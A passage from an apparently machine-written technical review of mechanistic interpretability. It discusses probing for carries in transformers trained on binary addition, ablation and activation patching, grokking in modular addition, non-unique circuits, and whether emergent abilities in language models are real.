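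The damage is also smaller than it looks from the percentages. In 16-bit addition, accuracy fell to 58.8%, but the average loss rose only to 0.031 nats per token. Accuracy must count whole answers, because if 41% of single bits had been wrong, the loss would have been at least 0.28 nats. If the errors are spread evenly over the answer, about 3% of the bits were wrong at 16 bits and about 2% at 32 and 64 bits. Accuracy in the table then falls further with length because longer answers have more chances for an error.

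A network with no information about carries would have to guess every answer bit after the first, giving a loss above 0.6 nats and an accuracy near zero. The ablated networks had losses between 0.029 and 0.046 nats, so they still had most of the information that carries provide. They could have stored it in other directions or computed it again in later layers. Naidu and colleagues describe quiet features as "causally necessary", but the results for the carry support only the weaker claim that the networks use the probed direction and lose some accuracy without it.

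### Uneven results for the first operand

The effect of removing the first operand varied much more. At 32 bits it raised the loss to 0.76 nats, slightly worse than guessing between 0 and 1. At 16 bits it had no effect, although no network can add without knowing the bits of both numbers.

The choice of layer may explain this. The researchers removed the feature at the layer where the probe could read it best, which may not be where the network uses it. If the network has already used the bit by that layer, removing it there has no effect. If it hasn't, a later attention layer can sometimes copy the bit again from its original position in the input. The networks for 16, 32 and 64 bits were trained separately and could differ in both respects. Repeating the ablation at every layer would test this explanation.

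The first operand is also hard to classify. It appears among the quiet features in the ablation results and in the plots of individual training runs for both addition and multiplication, but among the loud ones in the comparison across compute budgets. Both classifications could be correct, because a feature may emerge before the loss drops in one long run but not in separate networks trained with smaller budgets. The labels would then describe when a feature appears in a certain kind of experiment rather than a fixed property of the feature.

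### Ablations after the plateau

In their appendix, Naidu and colleagues list each network's accuracy before they removed anything. Accuracy was 100% for all three addition networks, whose losses were below 10⁻⁹ nats, nearly 100% for breadth-first search, about 95% for maximum subarray and 76.8% for multiplication. All the networks had left the plateau, and most had practically solved their tasks.

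The ablations therefore show that a trained network uses a direction from which a probe can read the carry. They don't show that the network was already using this information on the plateau, or that having it then caused the later drop in loss. Ablating the direction on the plateau wouldn't settle this either, because the network's answers are already mostly wrong. A better experiment would continue training from the plateau while removing the carry direction throughout, then compare the time of the drop with that in a control run that removes a different direction.

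One probing result makes it riskier to infer what a network represents on the plateau from what it represents once trained. For many quiet features, the probe's loss fell before the transition but rose again after it, though it stayed lower than for random networks. Naidu and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that networks with the largest budgets learn other representations. If so, the direction that matters in a finished network may differ from the one a probe finds on the plateau. The finished network could also have less need to keep the carry in linear form, since it can turn the carry directly into the next answer bit.

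### When the probe does part of the work

A probe may recover the carry because the network computed it, or because the activations contain the inputs and the probe computes the carry from them. The network may also compute a quantity without using it.

Binary addition makes the first problem unusually clear. Let u and v be the two input bits in a column and z the answer bit. The carry out of the column is 1 exactly when

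u + v − z ≥ 1.

If u and v are both 1, the left side is 1 or 2 and there is a carry. If both are 0, it is 0 or −1 and there is no carry. If they differ, the left side is 1 − z. The answer bit z is then 0 only when a carry has come in, and that carry passes on to the next column, so the left side is 1 when there is a carry and 0 when there is none.

A linear probe computes this kind of weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. The probe is applied at the position of z, so the network has already received z as input. If the network also fetches u and v from the same column, the probe can get every carry right, including those at the end of long chains. The comparison with a random network doesn't rule this out, because a random network has not learned to attend to the matching column. The carry results of Naidu and colleagues therefore show that the networks gathered relevant information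 while the loss was flat, but not that they had combined it into a carry.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with language, where a typical probe predicts a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which the network can't have learned to represent. A probe that predicts these labels well must have memorized them. They call a probe selective if it is accurate on the real task and inaccurate on the control task.

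Hewitt and Liang found that common probes on ELMo, a language model of the time, did poorly on selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. Dropout, a common method of limiting a network's capacity by switching off random units during training, did not make the more complex probes more selective, though other methods of limiting capacity did.

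Their control doesn't apply directly to binary numbers, because there is almost nothing to memorize when the vocabulary is only 0 and 1. One could instead probe for another function of the same three bits, such as whether at least two of u, v and z are 1. This is as easy for a linear probe as the carry, but it plays no part in addition. If a probe could read both equally well during the plateau, the network would probably have collected the bits without computing the carry. If it could read only the carry, that would be much better evidence that the network had computed it.

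The comparison with random networks is harder to pass in some tasks than in others. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examines transformers that find the digit at position D of a number N in base B. The formula is to divide N by Bᴰ, round down, and take the remainder after division by B. With N = 457, B = 10 and D = 1, this gives 45.7, then 45, then 5. Linear probes recovered the intermediate values from trained networks, at layers that roughly matched the order of the steps. But they also recovered them to a substantial degree from networks with the same design and random starting weights, so a high score for the trained network alone would have been misleading.

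Another way to meet the objection is to avoid training the probe on the quantity it is meant to detect. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) does this for networks that decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. It maps vectors from inside the network into the space of the network's output vectors using Procrustes alignment, which normally finds the best rotation from one set of vectors to another. It then checks whether the mapped vectors indicate which intermediate statements can be proved. In networks with more layers, this information became easier to read across the whole problem. Because the probe isn't fitted to the labels, it can't learn the logic itself, but it will miss anything the network stores in a form unlike its outputs.

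### Readable but not controllable

Control tasks don't address the second problem, that the network may not use what the probe reads. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) treats its probes only as descriptive for this reason. Its networks have to identify two operators that connect several numbers, and probes could read the second operator from the position of one input with 83% to 85% accuracy. To test for cause and effect, the paper replaces individual inputs and records whether the network's answer changes. Replacing an input that should be irrelevant to the operators changed the operators the network identified in at most 3% of cases.

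Carry probes can fail a test of this kind even when they are accurate. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) probed every layer of language models for the carry into each column, the carry out of it, and the answer digit, both in the question and partway through the models' written reasoning. The probes' accuracy on carries varied little between layers and dropped slightly during the written reasoning. The researchers then tried to change individual carries by moving the activations along the probes' directions, but the carries did not change correctly.

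The failure doesn't prove that these models work without carries, since they may represent a carry in a direction that the probe did not find, or restore the original value in a later layer. It does show that a probe can read the carry accurately without finding a direction that controls the model's output. The flat accuracy across layers is another reason for caution, because if a model computed the carry at a certain layer, we would expect the carry to become easier to read there.

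### How a network can learn a quiet feature

Gradient descent can produce a feature that doesn't lower the loss. One reason is that later positions in a transformer can attend to a vector, so training adjusts it to improve their predictions as well as the one at its own position. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin et al. (2026) study how different components of training contribute to such features. In a pretrained language model, they found that features with very high or very low influence on future tokens tend to be related to formal reasoning, such as code.

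The carry is also directly useful at one position, because the sum of two 16-bit numbers has 17 bits and the last is the carry out of the sixteenth column. A network that can predict only this bit lowers its average loss by about 0.04 nats, from roughly 0.65, which is easy to overlook on a graph. The network applies the same weights at every position, so attention that finds the right column for the last bit could make carries readable in other columns too. Gopalani and Hu's network learned the final carry during its plateau. The order in which carries became readable in the study by Naidu and colleagues fits this explanation less well, because those near the start of the answer came first.

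Intermediate results don't always become readable before the loss falls. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trains transformers on sequences generated from a hidden tree in which each level determines the one below. The loss fell in stages, and a probe could first read each hidden variable at the stage when the network first needed it. With three-level trees and three-layer networks, a probe applied after layer k could already reach the lowest loss possible at stage k.

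The difference probably arises because each further hidden variable in the tree task improves the prediction by itself, whereas a carry alone does not in most columns. Quiet features should therefore appear mainly in tasks where a partial result leaves the answer as uncertain as before.

### A measure that needs no guess

A probe can find only the intermediate results that researchers think to test for. The local learning coefficient (LLC) requires no such guess, because it measures the loss near a network's current weights. The more ways one can change the weights without increasing the loss, the lower the LLC.

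More exactly, the LLC describes how quickly the volume of weights with a loss less than ε above the current loss shrinks as ε decreases. If a network has a single weight w, currently 0, and its loss is w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. Halving ε divides the length of this interval by 2 to the power 1/2, and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near 0, and halving ε divides the length by only 2 to the power 1/4, so the LLC is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC.

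Real networks have too many weights for a direct calculation of the volume. Researchers instead take random steps near the current weights w*, with a pull toward low loss and another back toward w*, and average the loss over the places they visit. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, use the estimate

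LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at w*),

where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the steps favor low loss. They also apply it to one attention head at a time, by varying only the weights of that head. In a small language model, heads that followed a simple rule, such as matching brackets, tended to have lower values than heads that had memorized many common sequences of words. This supports the reading of the LLC as a measure of complexity, in the sense of how much information it takes to specify the weights.

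Researchers tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) in a one-layer transformer without MLPs that learned to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. With one attention head, the network reached 100% accuracy around step 100. Around step 1,000, its LLC started to fall and the pattern by which the head copied numbers to the output became more regular, while accuracy stayed the same.

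When the model had two heads, the LLC dropped as each head began to handle its own ranges of numbers. Earlier, both heads had handled all of them. Accuracy did not reflect this change, and a probe could have detected it only if someone had already suspected it. The heads split the numbers into more, smaller ranges when the lists had 20 numbers, and into wider ranges when the numbers could come from a larger set.

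The LLC is only loosely connected to this division of labor. It also fell in the network with one head, where no division was possible, and in other variants the size of the drop didn't match how specialized the heads were. When the training data contained noise, the LLC did not drop, and the two heads developed opposite patterns instead of dividing the numbers. In another small transformer, trained to compute running totals, the LLC rose and then leveled off as accuracy reached 100%, and the researchers found no later simplification. A fall in the LLC therefore indicates that the network has changed, but finding out how requires inspecting the weights.

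These changes also came after the network had solved the task, so they resemble the later rise in probe loss more than features that form while the loss is flat. The LLC is harder to interpret on a plateau before the loss has fallen, because the estimate assumes that w* is a local minimum, where no small change to the weights can lower the loss. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues point out that this is unlikely to hold during training, and they trust the order of the estimated values more than the values themselves. If a plateau lies near a saddle point, some nearby weights have a lower loss than w*, and the estimate can become negative.

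## Ablation and reverse engineering of trained networks

A probe can read a carry from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. To find out what the network uses, researchers change part of its computation and see how its answers change. They can also reverse engineer the network by working out its procedure from the weights and activations, then test their account with the same kind of change.

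### Removing and replacing activations

In an ablation, researchers replace the output of a component, such as an attention head, and measure how much worse the network performs. The common types differ in what they put in its place:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero, to find out how the network does when the component contributes nothing.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs. This keeps whatever is the same for every input, so it tests whether the network needs the part that varies.
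- Resampling ablation uses the component's output on another input, chosen at random. It also tests for the part that varies, but with a value that the component actually produces.

Suppose a head outputs 7 when a carry arrives and 5 when none does, and the next layer treats anything above 6 as a carry. If carries arrive in 45% of questions, the head's mean output is 5.9. Zero and mean ablation both make the network behave as if no carry ever arrived, so it gets 45% of questions wrong. Resampling replaces the head's output with its output on a random question, which signals the wrong carry 49.5% of the time.

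Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity on one question with its activity on a second, chosen question, rather than with an average or a random draw. In 457 + 368 = 825, the units column produces a carry, and in 451 + 368 = 819 it doesn't. Researchers run the network on both questions, then run it again on 457 + 368 with one head's output copied from the 451 + 368 run. If the head only supplies the carry into the tens column, the answer should change from 825 to 815. This is more informative than a drop in accuracy, because 815 is not the answer to either question.

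*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes noising from denoising. In noising, researchers run the network on a question it answers correctly and insert activations from an altered question. This tests which components are necessary for the behavior. In denoising, they insert the original activations into the run on the altered question, which tests which components are enough to restore the behavior. The results can differ. If two heads supply the same carry and either is enough, noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising one restores the answer. If the answer needs both heads, noising one breaks it, but denoising one doesn't restore it.

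Changing one component at a time can also make a component look essential when it isn't. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a small logic circuit with three components that breaks if any one of them is removed but still works if a certain pair is removed. The same would happen in a network where one head adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3.

### Unfamiliar activations and self-repair

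Ablation can give later layers values they never received in training, so the network may fail because those values are unfamiliar, not because it lacks information. In the example above, the head only ever outputs 5 or 7, so zero is far outside its range, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. A loss worse than guessing suggests this problem, because a network that only lacked the information could still guess. Quirke and Barez's addition network had such a loss on Base Add questions after they removed one head.

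Mean and resampling ablation partly answer this objection. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both keep a model closer to its usual activations. But the mean can be a value that never occurs. If a component places numbers around a circle, the mean is the center, where there are no numbers. Resampling avoids this, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled choice, although the inserted value may not fit with the network's other activations. Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest loss, so less of the damage comes from a badly chosen value.

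*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of altering the input and measuring the effect could lead to different interpretations. Researchers can check for this by repeating an experiment with another method. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

The other main objection is that ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because other components may compensate for its absence. *The Hydra Effect* describes such self-repair in language models. To address this, researchers can remove the suspected backups at the same time or use path patching, which Wang, Hoogland and colleagues describe as a way to isolate one computational path. Path patching changes what a later component receives along that path and keeps the other paths as they were, so the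 backups cannot respond. But it creates a combination of activations that the network would not produce by itself, so the first objection applies again.

Because a network may self-repair, a small effect is harder to interpret than a large, specific one. If patching a head changes the answer from 825 to 815, the head affects the carry. If patching it changes nothing, the network may not use the head, or it may have another source for the carry.

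### How a network adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse engineered a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. In a standard case of grokking, it soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the others until around 10,000 epochs (passes over the training data), when test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

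The network represents each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so going through all 113 numbers takes k turns around the circle. The procedure has four steps:

1. The embedding converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the MLP combine these values using trigonometric identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
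3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). It gets this score from the results of step 2, because it equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up the scores for several frequencies.

The score in step 3 is highest when c is the correct answer. The network needs no separate step to compute the remainder, because adding 113 to a number rotates its angle by k full circles, which leaves its direction unchanged.

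Step 4 separates the right answer from the wrong ones. With only the frequency k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number up scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the embeddings, attention weights and MLP activations were periodic. They then found that the weights from the MLP to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies w. The MLP activations along these directions closely matched the sines and cosines of w(a + b).

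They tested the account by replacing parts of the network with what it predicts. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation, and replacing these neurons' outputs with the formula raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ nats. Removing them instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing among 113 answers.

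The improvement from keeping only the ten directions is stronger evidence than the damage from removing them. Removing almost anything from a network can damage its performance, but keeping only those directions should have made performance worse if the network depended on anything outside them.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Knowing the final procedure allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it earlier in training. They wrote the network's output scores as a sum of waves in a and b, and calculated two losses with some of the waves removed:

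- For the restricted loss, they kept only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, along with a constant. A low value means that this part of the output is enough to answer the questions.
- For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and kept everything else, using only training questions. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies and survive this removal, so a high value means that the network relies on the trigonometric procedure even for questions it once memorized.

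These measures divide training into three phases:

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | already low |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the network keeps answering the training questions correctly but increasingly uses the trigonometric procedure to do so. The training loss doesn't reflect this change because it is low with either method. The test loss stays high, presumably because the memorized part still adds large wrong scores to new questions. The test loss drops suddenly during cleanup, when the network removes the memorized part.

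Nanda and colleagues attribute both later phases to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The trigonometric procedure needs smaller weights than memorizing thousands of answers. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and then more sharply during cleanup, and networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularization did not grok. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later account of grokking as competition between a memorizing and a generalizing circuit. It reports that this account correctly predicted ungrokking, in which a network loses its ability to generalize when training continues on too little data.

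According to the review, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to know the five frequencies before calculating either loss, and they could not predict when the test loss would drop. Both losses depend only on the output scores, so they don't show when each internal step formed. But they show that the network was gradually changing its procedure while its training and test losses were flat.

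Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a similar takeover in sparse parity. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples of a three-bit parity. At each stage of training, they removed neurons with small incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Before the network generalized, its predictions depended on a large, dense subnetwork. Afterward, they depended on six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. Shortly before the test loss fell, the weights of these neurons began to grow rapidly, while most others shrank.

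Merrill and colleagues constructed parity networks with six or eight neurons by hand, and suggest that the trained networks work the same way. The matching neuron counts are only a hint, because they did not trace the calculation inside the trained neurons. They also doubt that the stage before grokking is pure memorization. In a separate experiment on addition, networks that had not yet grokked could already answer about as many test questions as can be answered by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result in the training set.

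### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

Nanda and colleagues found the procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It requires multiplying values for a by values for b, which attention can do because attention weights multiply the vectors they apply to. With constant attention weights, the network can only add the two vectors before the MLP. The Pizza procedure starts with this sum, which is the midpoint between two points on the circle, up to a constant factor.

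The midpoint lies in the direction w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, so the network still has to double the angle. It can do so without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t. An MLP whose neurons set negative inputs to zero can compute |x| by adding the outputs of two neurons, one that receives x and one that receives −x. Taking absolute values also gives the same result for the two opposite directions.

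Besides measuring how the score for the right answer varied with a − b, Zhong and colleagues compared each output score's gradients with respect to the vectors for a and b, which show how sensitive the score is to changes in each. If a score depends only on x + y, its rates of change with x and y are equal, but if it contains the product xy, they usually differ, because the product changes at rate y with x and at rate x with y. The similarity between the gradients was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention. Constant attention treats the two numbers alike, so much of the 99% probably comes directly from the architecture.

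A more specific test kept only one of the circles in the embedding. A Pizza network should then fail when the difference between a and b puts them on opposite sides of that circle, because their midpoint is near the center whatever their sum. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum. The network with constant attention failed in this way, and its overall accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, each of which places different pairs of numbers opposite each other, its accuracy was 91.4%. The accuracy of the supposed Clock network did not depend on the difference between a and b, and with three circles it was 100%.

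With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the first network's output scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Without the comparison, 75% might have looked like reasonable support for the Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses artificial data to show the same problem. In that data, the waves suited to each procedure explained 81% of the variation produced by the other. The paper therefore also checks whether the right answer's score depends on the difference between the numbers.

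Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually between constant and ordinary. As it became more like ordinary attention, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched later. All these networks answered every validation question correctly, so high accuracy and a low final loss could not have distinguished the two procedures. Many other networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and at most 12% of deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles.

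Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who argue that the two procedures are the same, also compared 703 networks of each type. They recorded which pair of numbers activated each first-layer neuron most strongly. With both kinds of attention, the two numbers were usually close together on the neuron's circle, as one would expect if the network adds their vectors.

But their tables show that the two types still differ in gradient similarity. On a scale where zero means identical distributions, the difference was 0.78, compared with 0.21 for the index based on a − b, so their conclusion that the two types are very close on all measures seems too strong. They also found that ordinary attention acts as a weak nonlinearity, with a few first-layer neurons responding directly to a + b. Most plausibly, both types start by adding vectors, and ordinary attention contributes some multiplication of the kind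 the Clock requires.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more abstract description that covers both types, while acknowledging that they differ in detail. In both, a group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, which are about four apart for frequency 15 and modulus 59. Several groups together leave one answer, much as a number's remainders after division by several others can identify it.

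### Composing six symmetries of a triangle

Two networks that share an architecture and differ only in how they were trained can also reach the same accuracy with different procedures. A researcher observed this in an informal experiment with D3, the group of six rotations and reflections that leave an equilateral triangle looking the same. Each question listed six elements, and the network had to compose them in order.

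A network can compose six elements of D3 one step at a time, using a table of 6 × 6 = 36 entries that gives the result of composing any two elements. It can also memorize the answer to every question, which takes 6⁶ = 46,656 entries. The order of the elements matters in D3, which rules out some shortcuts, such as the one networks used in an earlier attempt with a chain of plus and minus signs, where they counted the minus signs.

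The procedure depended on which tokens contributed to the training loss and whether the layers shared their weights:

| Training loss | Separate weights in each layer | Same weights in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | No step-by-step composition | No step-by-step composition |
| Answer only | Partly step by step, in some runs | Usually step by step |
| Answer only, then all tokens | Kept the step-by-step procedure if already learned | Kept the step-by-step procedure if already learned |

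The researcher suspects that training on the answer alone helps because it frees the network to store intermediate results at the earlier positions. Ordinary training also requires those positions to predict the next token, which here is mostly random. Emphasizing longer compositions in the training data, in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9 : 16 : 25 : 36 for lengths one to six, also helped networks with separate weights. The results still varied with the random seed.

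The researcher compared two eight-layer networks with separate weights, both trained with this weighting. Model A learned first from the answer alone and then from all tokens, while model B learned from all tokens throughout. The logit lens applies a network's final output step to the residual stream after each layer to show what the network would predict there. In model A, the results of the six successive steps appeared at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5, although the second was barely above chance (26% compared with 17%). Model B showed no intermediate results above chance, and its final answer began to appear at layer 3, too early for the network to have carried out six steps one after another.

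Step-by-step composition needs each intermediate result only until the next step has used it. The researcher therefore zeroed the residual stream at each position, either at the layer where the result was needed or after it. Zeroing it afterward left both models at nearly 100% accuracy. Zeroing it at the layer where the result was needed destroyed model A's accuracy but not model B's. Model A did better when the zeroing was at the second position, where its intermediate result was also barely readable.

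The comparison partly answers the objection about unfamiliar values, because model B tolerated the same zeros. But zeroing removes everything at a position, so it doesn't establish that model A needed the intermediate result specifically. A more direct test would be to patch in the residual stream from a question with a different intermediate result and check whether the final answer changes to the one that result implies.

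The evidence that model B memorized all 46,656 answers is weaker, because three layers are also enough to compose neighboring elements in pairs and then combine the results. The researcher looked only for compositions that start with the first element, and so would have missed most of these results. Model B clearly did not follow the expected sequence, but it may have composed the elements another way instead of looking up the answer in a single table.

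### Whether an explanation is unique

More than one explanation of a network can pass the same causal tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons.

A search of a small network trained to compute XOR found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. Interpreting each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate gave an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. For example, a neuron that adds two input bits outputs 0, 1 or 2. It is an AND gate if only 2 counts as "on", and an OR gate if both 1 and 2 do.

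The ambiguity remained even when the search started from a proposed algorithm. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate results. They tested each match by changing the neurons' activations, as in patching, and checking whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

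As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but keeping only the simplest interpretations still left more than one. Some of the ambiguity comes from requiring every neuron to be interpreted as a logic gate. The neuron above is better described as adding its inputs than as computing AND or OR, and a test that used its exact output would favor that description.

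Results from larger models point in the same direction:

- *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behavior. A large network contains so many possible circuits that some must give nearly identical outputs.
- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits are not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and treats the different circuits as versions of one mechanism.
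- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that the circuit depends on reasonable choices in the analysis, and that the circuits it compares are not functionally interchangeable.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests groups of neurons in three families of language models, and often finds alternative groups for answers a model is uncertain about, but fewer for confident ones.

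A circuit is the part of a network that remains after researchers remove the rest, and different parts of the same network can give the same answers. Finding several circuits therefore doesn't mean that the network runs several procedures. The finding is weaker evidence about how the network works than about the method of finding circuits. It does mean that, even if a circuit reproduces the network's behavior, the complete network may work differently.

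Some of the non-uniqueness is also harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network must have more than one interpretation, because each depends on the chosen level of detail, and proposes a way to judge when interpretations are equivalent. Summing waves and narrowing the answer to evenly spaced numbers can both describe the same modular-addition network.

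Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network. Researchers who want to know which procedure the network uses need stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Nanda and colleagues partly did this by removing everything outside the ten directions, which lowered the loss. Researchers can also test the network on questions for which the explanations predict different answers. The one-circle network's failures on opposite numbers count against the Clock, however many other explanations would fit.

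## Observations of language-model pretraining

In experiments with small networks, researchers choose the subtasks and can plot a loss curve for each one. Language models train on ordinary text that isn't divided into subtasks, and their average loss falls smoothly. The parity experiments show that average loss can fall smoothly even when the losses on individual subtasks drop suddenly. To check whether this also happens in language models, researchers first have to decide which predictions to group together and how to score them.

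### Sudden abilities in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Arithmetic is one of its examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero at smaller sizes, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, another family of models, made a similar jump at 68 billion. Each score comes from a separate model, so the jumps are between model sizes, not during one model's training.

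In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring can create such jumps. The arithmetic tests gave credit only when the whole answer was right. If a model's loss is L nats per digit, it gives the correct digit a probability of about e^(−L). If errors on different digits are independent, it gets a five-digit answer entirely right with probability e^(−5L):

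| Loss per digit (nats) | Probability of each correct digit | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 0.001% |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.36 | 0.70 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 95% |

By the second row, the model has eliminated nearly half of its wrong digits, but its score for whole answers is still only 3%.

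Multiple-choice tests can have the same effect. If the probability a model gives the right option rises from 0.10 to 0.29 while a wrong option stays at 0.30, the model still gets no credit, but a slight further rise earns full credit. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under one of these two kinds of scoring.

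"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that apparent jumps in ability can result from how answers are scored. The paper tests this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Performance on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition improved smoothly with model size when it was measured by wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, even the smallest model got some whole answers right. Strict scoring also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks.

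Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that cross-entropy was already improving in small models whose accuracy was near chance.

A jump in accuracy is therefore poor evidence of a jump in learning. But smooth curves through four model sizes are also weak evidence that learning is gradual, since the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. The number of wrong digits is also an average. In the small networks of Zhao and colleagues, which learned the digits of a sum one after another, this number could fall fairly steadily while the loss on each digit dropped suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues write that their paper doesn't rule out emergent abilities.

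### Jumps in the loss itself

The argument about scoring applies when the loss per token falls smoothly and a strict score distorts that trend. It does not explain a sudden drop in cross-entropy on a single task, because cross-entropy reflects even small improvements in the probability of the correct answer. When the loss on a parity task drops suddenly from 1 bit to zero, the predictions have also changed suddenly, even if the weights changed gradually, as they did in the experiments of Barak and colleagues.

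In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in language-model performance that remain when the scoring metric changes. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese text and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve test sets, performance improved from the start as the average training loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems, performance stayed near chance until the training loss reached about 2.2 nats and then began to improve. The threshold was about the same for all three model sizes.

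On the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the right option, which stayed near chance until the same threshold. Their third measure was the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. It improved before the threshold, but only toward 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of four options a probability of 1/4 (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75). The early improvement therefore came from the models guessing less confidently, without knowing more of the answers.

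This is good evidence that some thresholds remain even with continuous scores. But the curves bend at the threshold and then rise gradually, so they look less like the sudden drops in parity experiments than the word "emergent" suggests. Exam questions draw on many kinds of knowledge, so the result doesn't show what the models had learned when their scores started to rise.

Two other works report abrupt changes that don't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, though none corresponds to a particular subtask. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to results that differ between random seeds and fall into two separate groups. An average over such runs could rise gradually even if each run either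 acquires an ability or fails to. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still can't say which ones reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

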